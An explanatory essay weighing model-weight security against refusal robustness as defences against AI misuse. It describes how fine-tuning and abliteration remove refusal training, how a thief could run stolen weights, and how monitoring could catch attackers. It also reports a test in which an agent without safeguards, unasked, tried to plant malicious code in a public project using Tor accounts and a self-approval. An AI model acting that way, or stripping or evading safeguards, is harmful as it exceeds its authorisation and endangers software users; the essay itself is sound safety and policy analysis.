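# Securing Model Weights or Making Models Refuse: Which Prevents More AI Misuse

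## Model weights, refusals and the question of where to put people

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to do harm, for example to write malware or to get help with a biological weapon. The most capable AI systems of 2026 are large language models, programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and can then answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer. Several of the companies that build them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, sell access over the internet and keep their best models on servers they control. These companies have to stop outsiders and their own staff from copying the models, which is called weight security. They also have to stop the models from helping customers who ask for dangerous things, even when they ask cleverly. A model's refusal robustness is how well it resists such requests.

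Much AI safety research goes into alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their developers intend. If ordinary training turns out to be enough for that, some alignment researchers and their funding would become available for other work, including work on misuse, which would still be a risk. The question is whether more of them should go to securing model weights or to making models refuse. The comparison assumes that ordinary training will be enough, though this is disputed. That assumption removes one common reason for securing weights, the worry that a model might copy itself off the company's servers against its developer's wishes, but people could still steal the weights. The comparison also concerns how much one more researcher would add to each field, which can be little even when the field is important.

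### What the file holds

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that represent what the model knows, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. To run the model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers and passes them through the weights, layer by layer, to produce the next piece of text. This doesn't require the training data or the machines that did the training.

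*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, describes the weights as the end product of the computing power, data and refinements of technique that make a model expensive. It cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who steals the weights avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture, which is the plan of how its layers fit together, and the computing power to run it. The thief might be able to work out the architecture from the structure of the file, and RAND put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

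Those prices are for 2024 models, and newer ones need more hardware. Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI put online in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and is a download of about 1.56 terabytes, according to Forkast News. Holding all of it in memory would take about twenty GPUs (the chips that run such models) with 80 gigabytes each. That is too much for a laptop, but three rented servers would be enough.

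Size also helps the defender, since a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice or block than one of a few pages, and a company can keep its weights in a few guarded places. RAND points out in a later report that algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI progress, are much harder to contain because they are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

### Safeguards inside the file and around it

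Developers put safeguards in two places, one of which is the model's weights. After a model has learned from raw text, they train it further on human or AI judgements of which answers are safe, so that it learns to decline harmful requests. This refusal training changes the weights, so any copy of the weights file includes its effects. Developers also keep a helpful-only version, without refusal training, to find out what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

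Everything else is outside the file, in the service the company runs around the model. A new customer may have to pass an identity check. Classifiers, which are separate models, read prompts or answers and block the dangerous ones. The company keeps logs, and staff can ban an account. Logs matter because a hacking campaign or a weapons project can consist of requests that each look harmless. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's document, explains that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days so that it can search across requests.

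Anthropic's paired releases show that a model's safeguards can change while its weights stay the same. In June 2026 it launched Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of vetted partners who defend critical software. Both run on the same weights, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable 5 has extra classifiers to detect requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts at distillation (training another model on Claude's answers) and work on building frontier AI. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that when a classifier triggers, the service can refuse the request or pass it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Nachez reports in *Same model, different safeguards* that Anthropic calls this layer a configuration overlay, which it applies when the model runs and which is distinct from the weights.

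A thief who copied Fable 5's weights would have Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers with chemical and biological weapons, though it did not think the model had crossed the company's threshold for novel ones.

Someone who stole the weights would still face the model's refusal training at first. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which again have identical weights, is inconsistent about this. It describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in one place and more permissive ones in another. But in tests, Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, so its refusal training was clearly in place.

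### Why refusal training does not survive theft

Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further, and a little training is enough to undo its refusals. Meta invested heavily in safety training for Llama 2-Chat, which it released for anyone to download in 2023. In an early demonstration, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) removed most of the effect of that training with one GPU and less than $200, as described in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*.

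Their method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, is a cheap form of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of chosen examples. At many points a model multiplies an input x by a matrix of weights W to get h = Wx. LoRA freezes W and adds a correction made from two thin matrices:

h = Wx + BAx

Training changes only A and B. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while A and B at rank 8 contain 16,000 in total. B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first, and any later change comes from training on the new examples. Lermen and colleagues used synthetic examples that paired harmful instructions with compliant answers.

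They then gave 783 harmful requests to the largest Llama 2-Chat model before and after fine-tuning. The original refused 744 of them and the fine-tuned model refused 5. General ability did not suffer. The score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 0.62 to 0.63, and the score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, went from 0.82 to 0.83. Neither exam measures skill at hacking or weapons work, and a count of refusals doesn't measure the quality of the answers the model did give. But the fine-tuning did not need to add dangerous knowledge, only to stop the model from refusing to provide what it had already learned.

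By 2026 the models had become far more capable, but removing their safeguards still cost hundreds of dollars. In April researchers from Constellation, Brown University and several other institutions evaluated Kimi K2.5, an earlier open-weight model from Moonshot AI, and found its dual-use capabilities similar to those of GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also removed its safeguards by fine-tuning, according to two second-hand accounts. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* puts the cost of computing at less than $500. An automated summary on dev.to reports that the work took about ten hours and reduced refusals from 100% to 5%, with core capabilities intact.

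First-hand results on smaller models support the same conclusion. *RefusalGuard* (2026) exposed models of 2 to 14 billion parameters to just ten harmful training examples each. After standard LoRA fine-tuning, attacks on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model succeeded 72% to 79% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The paper's proposed defence is a gentler way of fine-tuning, which a thief would have no reason to use.

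Besides fine-tuning, people can remove refusals with "abliteration", which finds the activity inside a model that goes with refusing and cancels it. CBS News notes that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated".

These experiments all used open-weight models because outsiders cannot lawfully obtain the weights of closed ones. The method does not depend on how the attacker got the weights, so there is little reason to expect a stolen model to resist it better. A developer could try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by filtering the training data. Lermen and colleagues thought this might help somewhat but would not deal with knowledge that has both good and bad uses. They knew of no technique that provably removes unsafe capabilities without compromising the model.

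The question's premise is that ordinary training reliably gets a model to do what its trainer intends. If that is true, training should work for a thief as well, which if anything makes the problem worse.

### Five routes to the capability

Weight security is meant to prevent theft, and refusal robustness is meant to prevent jailbreaks. Attackers have three other routes. Distillation copies part of a model's capability by training another model on its answers. Open weights are free to download, and when they are nearly as good as closed models, they give attackers an alternative that neither safeguard affects. Privileged access means using a model through an account, job or contract that comes with fewer safeguards.

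| Route | What the attacker needs | Safeguard that meets it | Can the developer undo the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | An account and an input that works | Refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, bans | Mostly: it can block the input and the account, but the answers are out |
| Theft | A way into the developer's systems, or an insider; then GPUs | Weight security | No |
| Distillation | Thousands of the model's answers and a model to train on them | Classifiers for distillation, shortened reasoning, account checks | Partly: it can cut off access, but the copy stays |
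| Open weights | A download and GPUs | Refusal training, until someone removes it | No |
| Privileged access | A vetted account, a job, or someone else's credentials | Vetting, access controls, logging | Mostly: it can revoke access, but the answers are out |

The routes differ most in the last column. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) points out that a developer hosting its own model can monitor how customers use it, change the model, restrict access or shut it off, but nobody can recall an open-weight model. Stolen weights can't be recalled either. In both cases, the weights come without the safeguards on the developer's hosted service. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the open-weight model GLM-5.2, can protect its own service, but those protections disappear once someone runs the weights on their own hardware, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability.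 On safety, it didn’t*.

Distillation falls between jailbreaks and theft. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts an attack as successful when someone collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and uses them to get a real improvement on high-risk tasks. To make the transcripts less useful, the company shortens or paraphrases the model's visible reasoning before the customer sees it. It says these defences are not yet highly robust against deliberate bypass.

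Privileged access can extend to far more people than the phrase suggests. According to the same account, from May 2025 to April 2026 about 50,000 people who rated answers for Anthropic's contractors worked without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

The routes affect one another, which makes them harder to rank. Anthropic expects stealing the weights to become relatively more attractive as tighter customer checks and distillation defences make it harder to use the model without safeguards in any other way.

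### RAND's scale of weight protection

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined a security level to match each:

- SL1 stops amateurs (OC1), such as hobbyist hackers and people who spray untargeted attacks across the internet.
- SL2 stops most opportunistic professionals (OC2), who make a moderate effort or have no particular target.
- SL3 stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3), a class that takes in disgruntled employees, industrial spies and well-resourced terrorist groups.
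- SL4 stops most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4), the kind that top states can run more than 100 times a year.
- SL5 stops most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5), which mount only a handful of them.

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it, and the number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND says that a system at any of the first four levels can "likely" thwart its attackers, but only that one "could plausibly" claim this of a system at SL5. RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since begun to turn it into a standard for data centres.

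The classes of attacker differ widely in ability. For example, in the press release for its study, RAND (2024) estimated that an amateur would have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance. These estimates assume a victim with only basic security.

An amateur with an account can at least try a jailbreak, while stealing weights from a company at SL3 should take a state, or something close to it. But if a state loses control of its copy, or a thief posts the file online, everyone with fewer resources can get the model too. Anthropic's protections aim to stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with unknown exploits. The company says no frontier developer currently meets the standard needed to stop those last two groups.

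## The case for putting weight security first

People who put weight security first argue that a stolen model can do far more harm than a jailbroken one. Their case has five premises:

1. Theft removes every safeguard at once. The classifiers, logs and account checks stay behind on the developer's servers, and the thief can train away the refusals.
2. Nobody can reverse a theft. A developer can patch a jailbreak and ban an account, but it can't recall a file.
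3. The thief can retrain the model for new purposes and run it where the developer sees nothing.
4. The likeliest thieves are states, which can do more with the model than anyone else.
5. Work on refusals has no effect on a stolen copy.

Jeffrey Ladish made most of this argument in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Ladish runs Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies AI misuse, and was one of the first people to work on security at Anthropic. He also co-authored the Llama 2-Chat experiment, and concluded from such work that a developer can't align a model in a way that prevents misuse by someone who has the weights.

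Ladish also worried about theft because keeping a very capable model under control may take a lot of care, and a government desperate enough to steal one is unlikely to be careful. This concern is much weaker if ordinary training is enough to make models do what their developers intend, but that would not much weaken his point about misuse.

RAND's researchers singled out weights partly because so much of a model's cost goes into producing that one file. Another reason, co-author Sella Nevo said when RAND published the study, is that AI security had been mainly a commercial concern, but more capable models could do real damage in the hands of bad actors. The study lists 38 ways to get at the weights, from tricking an employee to a military takeover. Dan Lahav, another co-author, said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that some are classic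 hacking methods and others may be specific to weights. Experts disagree about how dangerous leaked weights would be, according to the same article.

### Why a theft can't be undone

A developer that discovers a jailbreak can retrain a classifier to catch it and close the accounts that used it. If the weights are stolen, the developer can fix the hole in its security, but this only protects the next model, and the thief keeps the old one for as long as it is useful.

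Suppose a jailbreak works for two weeks before the developer patches it, while a stolen model stays more capable for a year than any model people can download. If both cause the same harm per day, one theft does as much harm as 26 jailbreaks. These numbers are illustrative, but the thief could well do more harm per day, since no one can limit how much he uses the model.

The developer may also never find out that its weights were stolen. Ladish says victims never detect most attacks by states. He bases this on leaked records from the US National Security Agency (NSA), which list many more targets than there are publicly known hacks. Nobody has confirmed a theft of a leading closed model's weights. Ladish said in 2024 that he expected it had already happened, but offered no direct evidence.

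The difference between weight theft and jailbreaks is smaller than it looks, because attackers who lose one jailbreak can search for another and open new accounts. The comparison is therefore between a single theft and a series of jailbreaks, and how often attackers find new ones depends on how good the refusals are. A jailbreak can also do permanent damage, since someone who gets a working recipe for a pathogen still has it after the developer closes the account.

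How much the irreversibility of weight theft matters depends on whether an attacker needs the model once or many times. Attackers running a hacking campaign need it continuously, since each new target means new work. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic thinks real help towards a biological weapon also takes repeated use, over weeks, which would give the developer time to notice. The AI commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks a single conversation could be enough for a group stuck on one step. A lasting copy is worth much more than a brief jailbreak if Anthropic is right, but the difference is smaller if thezvi is, and irreversibility is then a weaker reason to favour weight security.

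### Running a model unobserved

Developers can catch some misuse only by comparing many requests over time. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has seen attackers use a customer's compromised account or access key against that same customer, and that it caught several of these attacks only this way. Someone who steals the weights and runs them on their own servers sends the developer no requests to compare.

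A test in July 2026 gives some idea of what a model can do without its usual safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government evaluator, ran one challenge 122 times across several models with real internet access. According to the same account of Anthropic's risk report, models acted against real targets in ten of the runs, and Mythos 5, with its safeguards removed, took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. It registered accounts through Tor, a network that hides users' locations, hid the code in a genuine bug fix, and used a second account to approve the change.

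Nobody had asked for these attacks, so the test is mainly evidence about control, but it also shows skills that a thief could use on purpose. The institute was monitoring the test and could report what it saw, but nobody outside a thief's organisation would be monitoring a stolen model.

A thief can also modify the model for their own purposes. A military that stole the weights could fine-tune them on classified material that no AI company has, or on records of its own past hacking operations. A jailbreaker, by contrast, can use only the model the developer currently serves. Ladish worried that a thief would go further and train the stolen model on a larger scale.

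### States as thieves

Ladish illustrates the threat with thefts from victims that had strong reasons to protect themselves. The United States spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property for the F-35 fighter. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure companies that worked on it, used them to reach others, and took many of the designs. China then built a similar-looking aircraft.

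Chinese hackers also stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, including background checks on people with security clearances. The database did not include CIA officers, so China could look for those posing as diplomats by checking which diplomats were missing from it. The United States had to withdraw a number of officers from their posts.

According to Ladish, the most capable states can break into almost any target, but doing so is expensive. They often rely on flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about, and using such a flaw risks exposing it. States therefore have to be selective. Ladish expects the leading AI companies to be among their top targets, so he thinks these companies need SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels.

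Arnold (2025) made a similar case in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, published in the online national security magazine War on the Rocks. He thinks Chinese intelligence services are very likely already targeting American AI companies. He relies heavily on an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, which judged that China's spying capabilities probably already give it access to important intellectual property, including weights. Gladstone AI also described an attack that reconstructs a small model's architecture from the power its hardware uses. This would help a thief who had the weights but didn't know how the model's layers fit together.

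Arnold's greatest fear, though, is that China reaches artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) before the United States and gains lasting military and economic superiority. That could be a reason to protect weights even if nobody ever used a stolen model in an attack, so a comparison of ways to prevent misuse should count only part of his argument. His remedies are also mostly for governments, such as security clearances for staff and audited data centres.

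Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that foreign AI companies could pass copied capabilities to military, intelligence and surveillance agencies, and that authoritarian governments could then use them for hacking, disinformation and mass surveillance. The warning is about distilled models, but stolen weights would provide the original model's full capabilities. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping both distillation and weight theft.

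States have the best chance of stealing weights, but other groups could steal them too, so the case for protecting weights doesn't depend entirely on states. Ladish mentions Lapsus$, a loosely organised hacking group that he half-jokingly calls teenagers. In 2022 it got into Nvidia, which designs AI chips, by tricking people, and took source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords. It also stole source code from Microsoft. In February 2026 Anthropic said its protections aren't meant to stop about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources.

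### The computing power a thief needs

One objection is that the weights are useless without a great deal of hardware. How much depends on what the thief wants to do.

Take a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each. The file is one terabyte. Thirteen GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory could just hold it, and sixteen, which is two standard servers, would leave room for the text the model is working on. If a GPU costs $3 an hour to rent, which is an assumption, running sixteen of them all year costs:

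16 × $3 × 8,760 hours ≈ $420,000

The next question is how much work they can do. Producing one token takes roughly two calculations for every parameter, or 2 trillion in total. A GPU of the kind that AI companies bought in large numbers in 2023 and 2024 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at best. If it manages a tenth of that in practice, its output is:

(0.1 × 10¹⁵) ÷ (2 × 10¹²) = 50 tokens per second

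That is around the speed of one AI agent working without a break, so a thief with two servers could run about sixteen agents at once. Running 10,000 agents would take about 10,000 GPUs and cost about $260 million a year. This estimate is rough because many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which makes them several times cheaper to run, while reading long documents adds to the cost.

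A criminal group with half a million dollars could therefore use a stolen model, but only on a small scale. That could be enough to design a weapon or break into a few valuable targets, though not to attack thousands of companies at once. A state with its own data centres could do the larger attacks too.

Developers increasingly get better answers from models by scaling up inference, the computing a model does when someone uses it. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, pointed out in a 2025 essay that if the best results need a lot of computing for every question, securing the weights matters less, because a thief has to pay for that computing each time. This weakens the fear that a leaked file would give everyone the full power of a leading model. It applies less to Ladish and Arnold's main concern, states that can afford the hardware.

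### A state that could build its own

A state with that much hardware might also train a model itself. Arnold accepts that China could develop artificial general intelligence more or less on its own. In that case, theft would only help China develop it sooner, and the added harm would depend on how much time the theft saved.

Model 2, Anthropic's most capable known model in the summer of 2026, is used only inside the company, and its lead over other models is hard to judge. thezvi notes that it was 1.5 points ahead of Anthropic's other models on a general capability index, which he translates into about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models could stand in for Anthropic's own researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. He suspects that the index understates the difference.

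If stealing a model gives only a month's head start, a state close behind has little reason to risk an expensive operation. But a model that is unusually good at AI research could help the state build its own models faster, so a state that is already building models may still have reason to steal one. China already had its own aircraft industry when it took the F-35 designs. A successful theft also costs little compared with the research it replaces, even if the head start is short.

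### Models and discoveries that stay inside the company

Refusing requests from the public offers no protection for a model that the public can't use. Anthropic told Axios that it regularly trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, including Model 2 (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). An outsider can't jailbreak such a model without first getting into the company's systems or using an insider's access. If companies keep their most dangerous models to themselves, security will be the only way to reduce a growing share of the risk.

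thezvi thinks it would be extremely bad if someone stole Model 2. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, argues that companies should secure their internal models first. It warns that stolen models at these capability levels could speed up cyber attacks or lead to new pandemics.

An NSA warning gives an example of what might be worth stealing. Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that AI companies had privately told the US government about previously unknown weaknesses in current encryption. Encryption protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets by making them unreadable without a key. The NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" and told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to move to stronger encryption immediately.

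CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* explains that intelligence agencies collect encrypted data they can't yet read and keep it until they can. Upgrading encryption now won't protect the data they have already taken. The NSA said an adversary that obtained the discoveries, by theft or through its own research, could in theory decrypt a great deal of sensitive Western data, according to 聯合新聞網's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Taiwanese summary of a Financial Times report.

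It is unclear how serious the discoveries are. In a joint statement with two other US government bodies, the NSA said they "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". An official would not say which companies had made them, but said the discoveries were different from a theoretical result that Anthropic had published that week. Gupta writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that both companies had developed software that could break some encryption standards, but the other reports don't support such a strong claim.

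The example is also imperfect support for weight security. A spy who wants a known weakness needs only a description of it, perhaps a few pages long, and a limit on moving terabytes out of a data centre won't stop that. The weights would help the spy find the next weakness. If the model that found the known weakness is on sale to the public, a jailbreaker could try to get it to repeat the work, so refusals would matter too.

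### Why companies might do too little

Companies already have good reasons to protect their weights, which are extremely valuable to them. In 2024, Ladish thought these reasons could get a company to SL3 or perhaps SL4 but were unlikely to get it to SL5, partly because SL5 is so difficult and expensive. He guessed that it would cost about a third of an AI company's budget and cited RAND's estimate that the necessary research could take five years. A company that paid for this when its competitors did not would fall behind them. In 2026, a Financial Times report still placed Anthropic and OpenAI at SL3 or just below, though Daily Sabah says Reuters could not verify the report.

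Ladish nevertheless called securing weights one of the most tractable problems in AI safety. He argued that, unlike alignment, it requires no new fundamental science, because engineers already know how to secure most of the parts. The remaining research includes work on special chips that would protect the weights even if an attacker controlled the rest of the machine. Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen by the time he spoke.

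But he also thought SL5 would need heavy government involvement. Only states can test a company against the methods other states use, and governments are better at vetting staff for spies. The problem is therefore solvable, but researchers can't solve it by themselves.

### When stronger refusals make theft more attractive

Anthropic expects theft of its models' weights to become more attractive as it closes the other routes to their full capability. In its August 2026 risk report, as paraphrased by ai.rud.is, the company also says two trends make theft harder to prevent: it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and its models are improving faster than its defences.

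A simple formula helps to show when stronger refusals would push an attacker towards theft. Suppose an attacker could get what he wants through a jailbreak at cost J, through distillation at cost D or through theft at cost T. He will choose the cheapest:

cost to the attacker = min(J, D, T)

If a jailbreak costs $50,000 and stealing the weights costs $5 million, making jailbreaks ten times harder also makes the attack ten times more expensive. Once jailbreaks and distillation both cost more than $5 million, further work on refusals no longer helps against this attacker, because he steals the weights instead and keeps a complete copy.

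That point depends on the attacker. A state with excellent hackers may have reached it already, especially if it wants to use the model heavily and in secret. Most people have no realistic way to steal a file from a well-guarded data centre, so any improvement in refusals still makes misuse harder for them. The formula also implies that making theft harder does not stop someone who can get the same help from an easy jailbreak.

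## The case for putting refusal robustness first

People who put refusals first are mainly worried about attackers who couldn't steal a model. A terrorist group has little chance of copying terabytes out of a well-defended data centre, but any of its members can open an account with an AI company. Better weight security would do nothing to stop such a group, but a model that reliably refuses could deny it help.

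Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, describes this threat as weak actors gaining offence-dominant capabilities. A capability is offence-dominant if it helps attackers much more than defenders. Designing a pathogen probably qualifies, because a disease can spread faster than anyone can produce a vaccine. Finding software flaws may not, because defenders can use the same AI to find and fix them.

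Shlegeris's example is terrorists who use AI to design a biological weapon they couldn't have made without it. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried seriously to produce biological weapons in the 1990s and failed. Shlegeris would respond to this threat by training models to refuse robustly or by keeping dangerous knowledge out of their training data. He recommends computer security for a separate danger, that people who are already powerful will use AI to gain far more power.

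### O'Gara's argument for robust refusals

O'Gara (2023) argued in *Adversarial Robustness Could Help Prevent Catastrophic Misuse* that more safety researchers should work on adversarial robustness, which is how well a model holds up against inputs designed to make it fail, such as jailbreaks. O'Gara reasoned that AI could help people cause catastrophes, that models trained to refuse still complied when users attacked them cleverly, and that research could make such attacks succeed less often.

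One of O'Gara's examples came from a class at MIT. In an hour, undergraduates got chatbots to suggest four pathogens that could cause a pandemic and to explain how someone might make them. O'Gara conceded that the models of 2023 lacked key information and might be no more use to a terrorist than a textbook or a search engine. But he quoted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who told Congress he expected that to change in two to three years.

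He didn't expect an easy solution. Researchers had published thousands of papers on adversarial robustness in a decade, and Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher in the field, estimated that about 90% of the proposed defences were roughly useless. Even on the simple task of classifying small images, the most robust models got three out of ten wrong under a limited attack.

But O'Gara thought a defence that stops only some attackers is still worth having, because most people don't know how to invent a new attack. This argument strongly favours refusals if the attackers are unskilled. A safeguard that a specialist can break in a week might stop a terrorist cell with no specialist. The argument is less convincing once specialists publish their methods, because the cell can then copy them.

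O'Gara assumed that closed models would be more dangerous than open ones and that malicious people would be able to use the closed ones. The second assumption holds for any model sold to the public. On the first, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the best closed models about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones. If that is right, even perfect refusals or perfect weight security would keep a new capability from weak attackers for only about six months, unless the developers of open-weight models held it back.

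In the comments on the post, Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, doubted that preventing misuse through a company's service was the best use of most people's time. Another commenter objected that a general argument about misuse also had to address stolen weights. Greenblatt agreed, limited his claim to misuse through the service, and added that preventing theft seemed very useful. O'Gara's post doesn't compare refusals with weight security. He said he had avoided claiming that robustness was the best thing for any particular person to work on, and he thought it should make up no more than 5% or 10% of safety-focused researchers' work at the time.

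### How many people can try each route

Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a public model, and can try again the next day. Far fewer people work with the weights. Suppose a model has 100 million users and 300 employees have access to its weights, and that one person in ten million would use AI to commit mass murder. These figures are assumptions, but they show the size of the difference:

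users: 100,000,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 10 dangerous people

employees: 300 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.00003 dangerous people

A company can also reduce the number of employees with access to the weights. RAND notes that most uses of the weights don't require being able to read the whole file, so staff can work through interfaces that resist copying. Reducing the number of people who use the model, however, would mean giving up customers.

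This comparison leaves out thieves who don't work for the company. They can break in over the network, and a spy agency can choose an employee to bribe or threaten, or plant one of its own. RAND includes all of these in its list of ways to steal weights, and the experts it consulted generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk. The numbers are therefore good evidence about lone killers and small groups, who are rare and have to get in by themselves, but they are little help in estimating how likely a state is to succeed.

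### Why states might do less harm with a stolen model

States are the actors most likely to steal model weights, but they have reasons not to use a stolen model for the worst attacks. A government that released a pandemic pathogen would risk retaliation and might be unable to keep the disease out of its own population. It may also need the model less. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a large secret biological weapons programme decades before language models existed. A small group without such a programme would gain more from the same help, and it may have less to lose.

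States are also unlikely to put a stolen model online, Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, because they would suffer diplomatically if the world learned of the theft. A developer could train its model to give a hidden response to a secret passphrase, then identify a stolen copy by trying the passphrase on it. Hacktivists might want to publish the weights on principle, but Banerjee thinks they are very unlikely to succeed in stealing them. That could change if AI helps attackers far more than defenders.

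Even so, Banerjee is more worried about states than about weaker thieves. He lists mass surveillance and weapons development among the possible uses of a stolen model. He also thinks a country that is behind in AI could catch up dramatically by stealing an unreleased model that speeds up research. Fear of retaliation does little to prevent these uses, because a government can watch its own citizens or develop weapons in secret. So deterrence is a good reason to worry less about a state causing a pandemic with a stolen model, but not about state theft in general.

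### Who pays for which safeguard

Another argument for refusals is that companies already have a commercial motive to pay for weight security. A stolen model could end up with a competitor, whereas a jailbreak that helps a terrorist mostly hurts people who aren't the company's customers. If companies spend heavily on protecting their weights, outside researchers may be able to add more by working on refusals. But as Ladish warned, the commercial motive is unlikely to get a company to SL5, so a determined state could still steal its weights.

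Companies also have commercial reasons to prevent misuse. Greenblatt pointed out that serious harm from a model would be a huge threat to its developer's business. Anthropic already seems willing to annoy some customers to prevent such harm, since Astral Codex Ten takes how quickly Claude Fable refuses as a sign of how worried the company is about bioterrorism. The difference in incentives is fairly small, at least for companies that expect the public to blame them for an attack.

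### Catching attackers with imperfect refusals

Greenblatt also questions whether companies need much better refusals. In Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, he assumes that a small team of non-experts would need hundreds or perhaps thousands of answers to build a biological weapon. The company would then have many chances to catch the team.

He would remove most biology from the main model's training data and offer a separate biology model to customers who proved their identity, for instance with a passport. Several other models would check the requests and answers, and human experts would read the most suspicious ones. The company would ban anyone it caught misusing the model and report suspected terrorists to the FBI.

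Suppose an attack takes 100 requests, and each has a 5% chance of being caught:

chance of catching the attacker = 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

The checks could therefore miss 95% of dangerous requests and still stop almost every attacker. But this assumes that each request is a fresh chance to catch the attacker. A jailbreak that gets past the checks once might get past them every time, in which case someone who makes 100 requests is hardly more likely to be caught than someone who makes one. Greenblatt hopes to prevent this by using a varied set of checks and banning people before they can experiment.

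The result also depends on how much help an attacker needs and how many attackers there are. With ten requests instead of 100, the chance of catching an attacker falls to 40%. Greenblatt thinks so few answers probably wouldn't help much, but says he isn't a biosecurity expert and that this might be a crux. If 200 groups each made 100 requests, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one finished without being caught. To limit this risk, Greenblatt says the company should shut the service down or greatly strengthen its checks once the FBI has more than three investigations open.

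O'Gara replied that the checks are also AI models, so attackers can try to fool them. The alternative is for people to read everything. He estimated that this would cost $6.25 a month per ChatGPT Plus subscriber, who pays $20, even if reviewers earned only $5 an hour. More robust automatic checks could cut the cost by 90% or 99%. Greenblatt agreed that better robustness would help considerably, though he didn't think his plan required it.

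Much of Greenblatt's plan is work on the filters around a model, so it supports research on filters but weakens the case for trying to build a model that always refuses harmful requests. The plan's only protection against misuse of stolen weights is the removal of biology data, which would leave a thief with a less dangerous main model.

### How much a model helps a novice

The case for refusals depends on weak actors becoming much more dangerous with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into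 cells.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial gives some idea of what a novice could do after getting past a company's filters. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out the methods themselves and choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

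The main measure was whether someone completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so, a difference that could easily be chance. More of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the steps of the tasks overall.

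Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the evidence from all five tasks in an analysis they added after seeing the results. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could make novices somewhat less likely to succeed or more than twice as likely. The estimate for the three core tasks together was 1.32, which would add about two successes per hundred novices to the internet group's 6.6% success rate.

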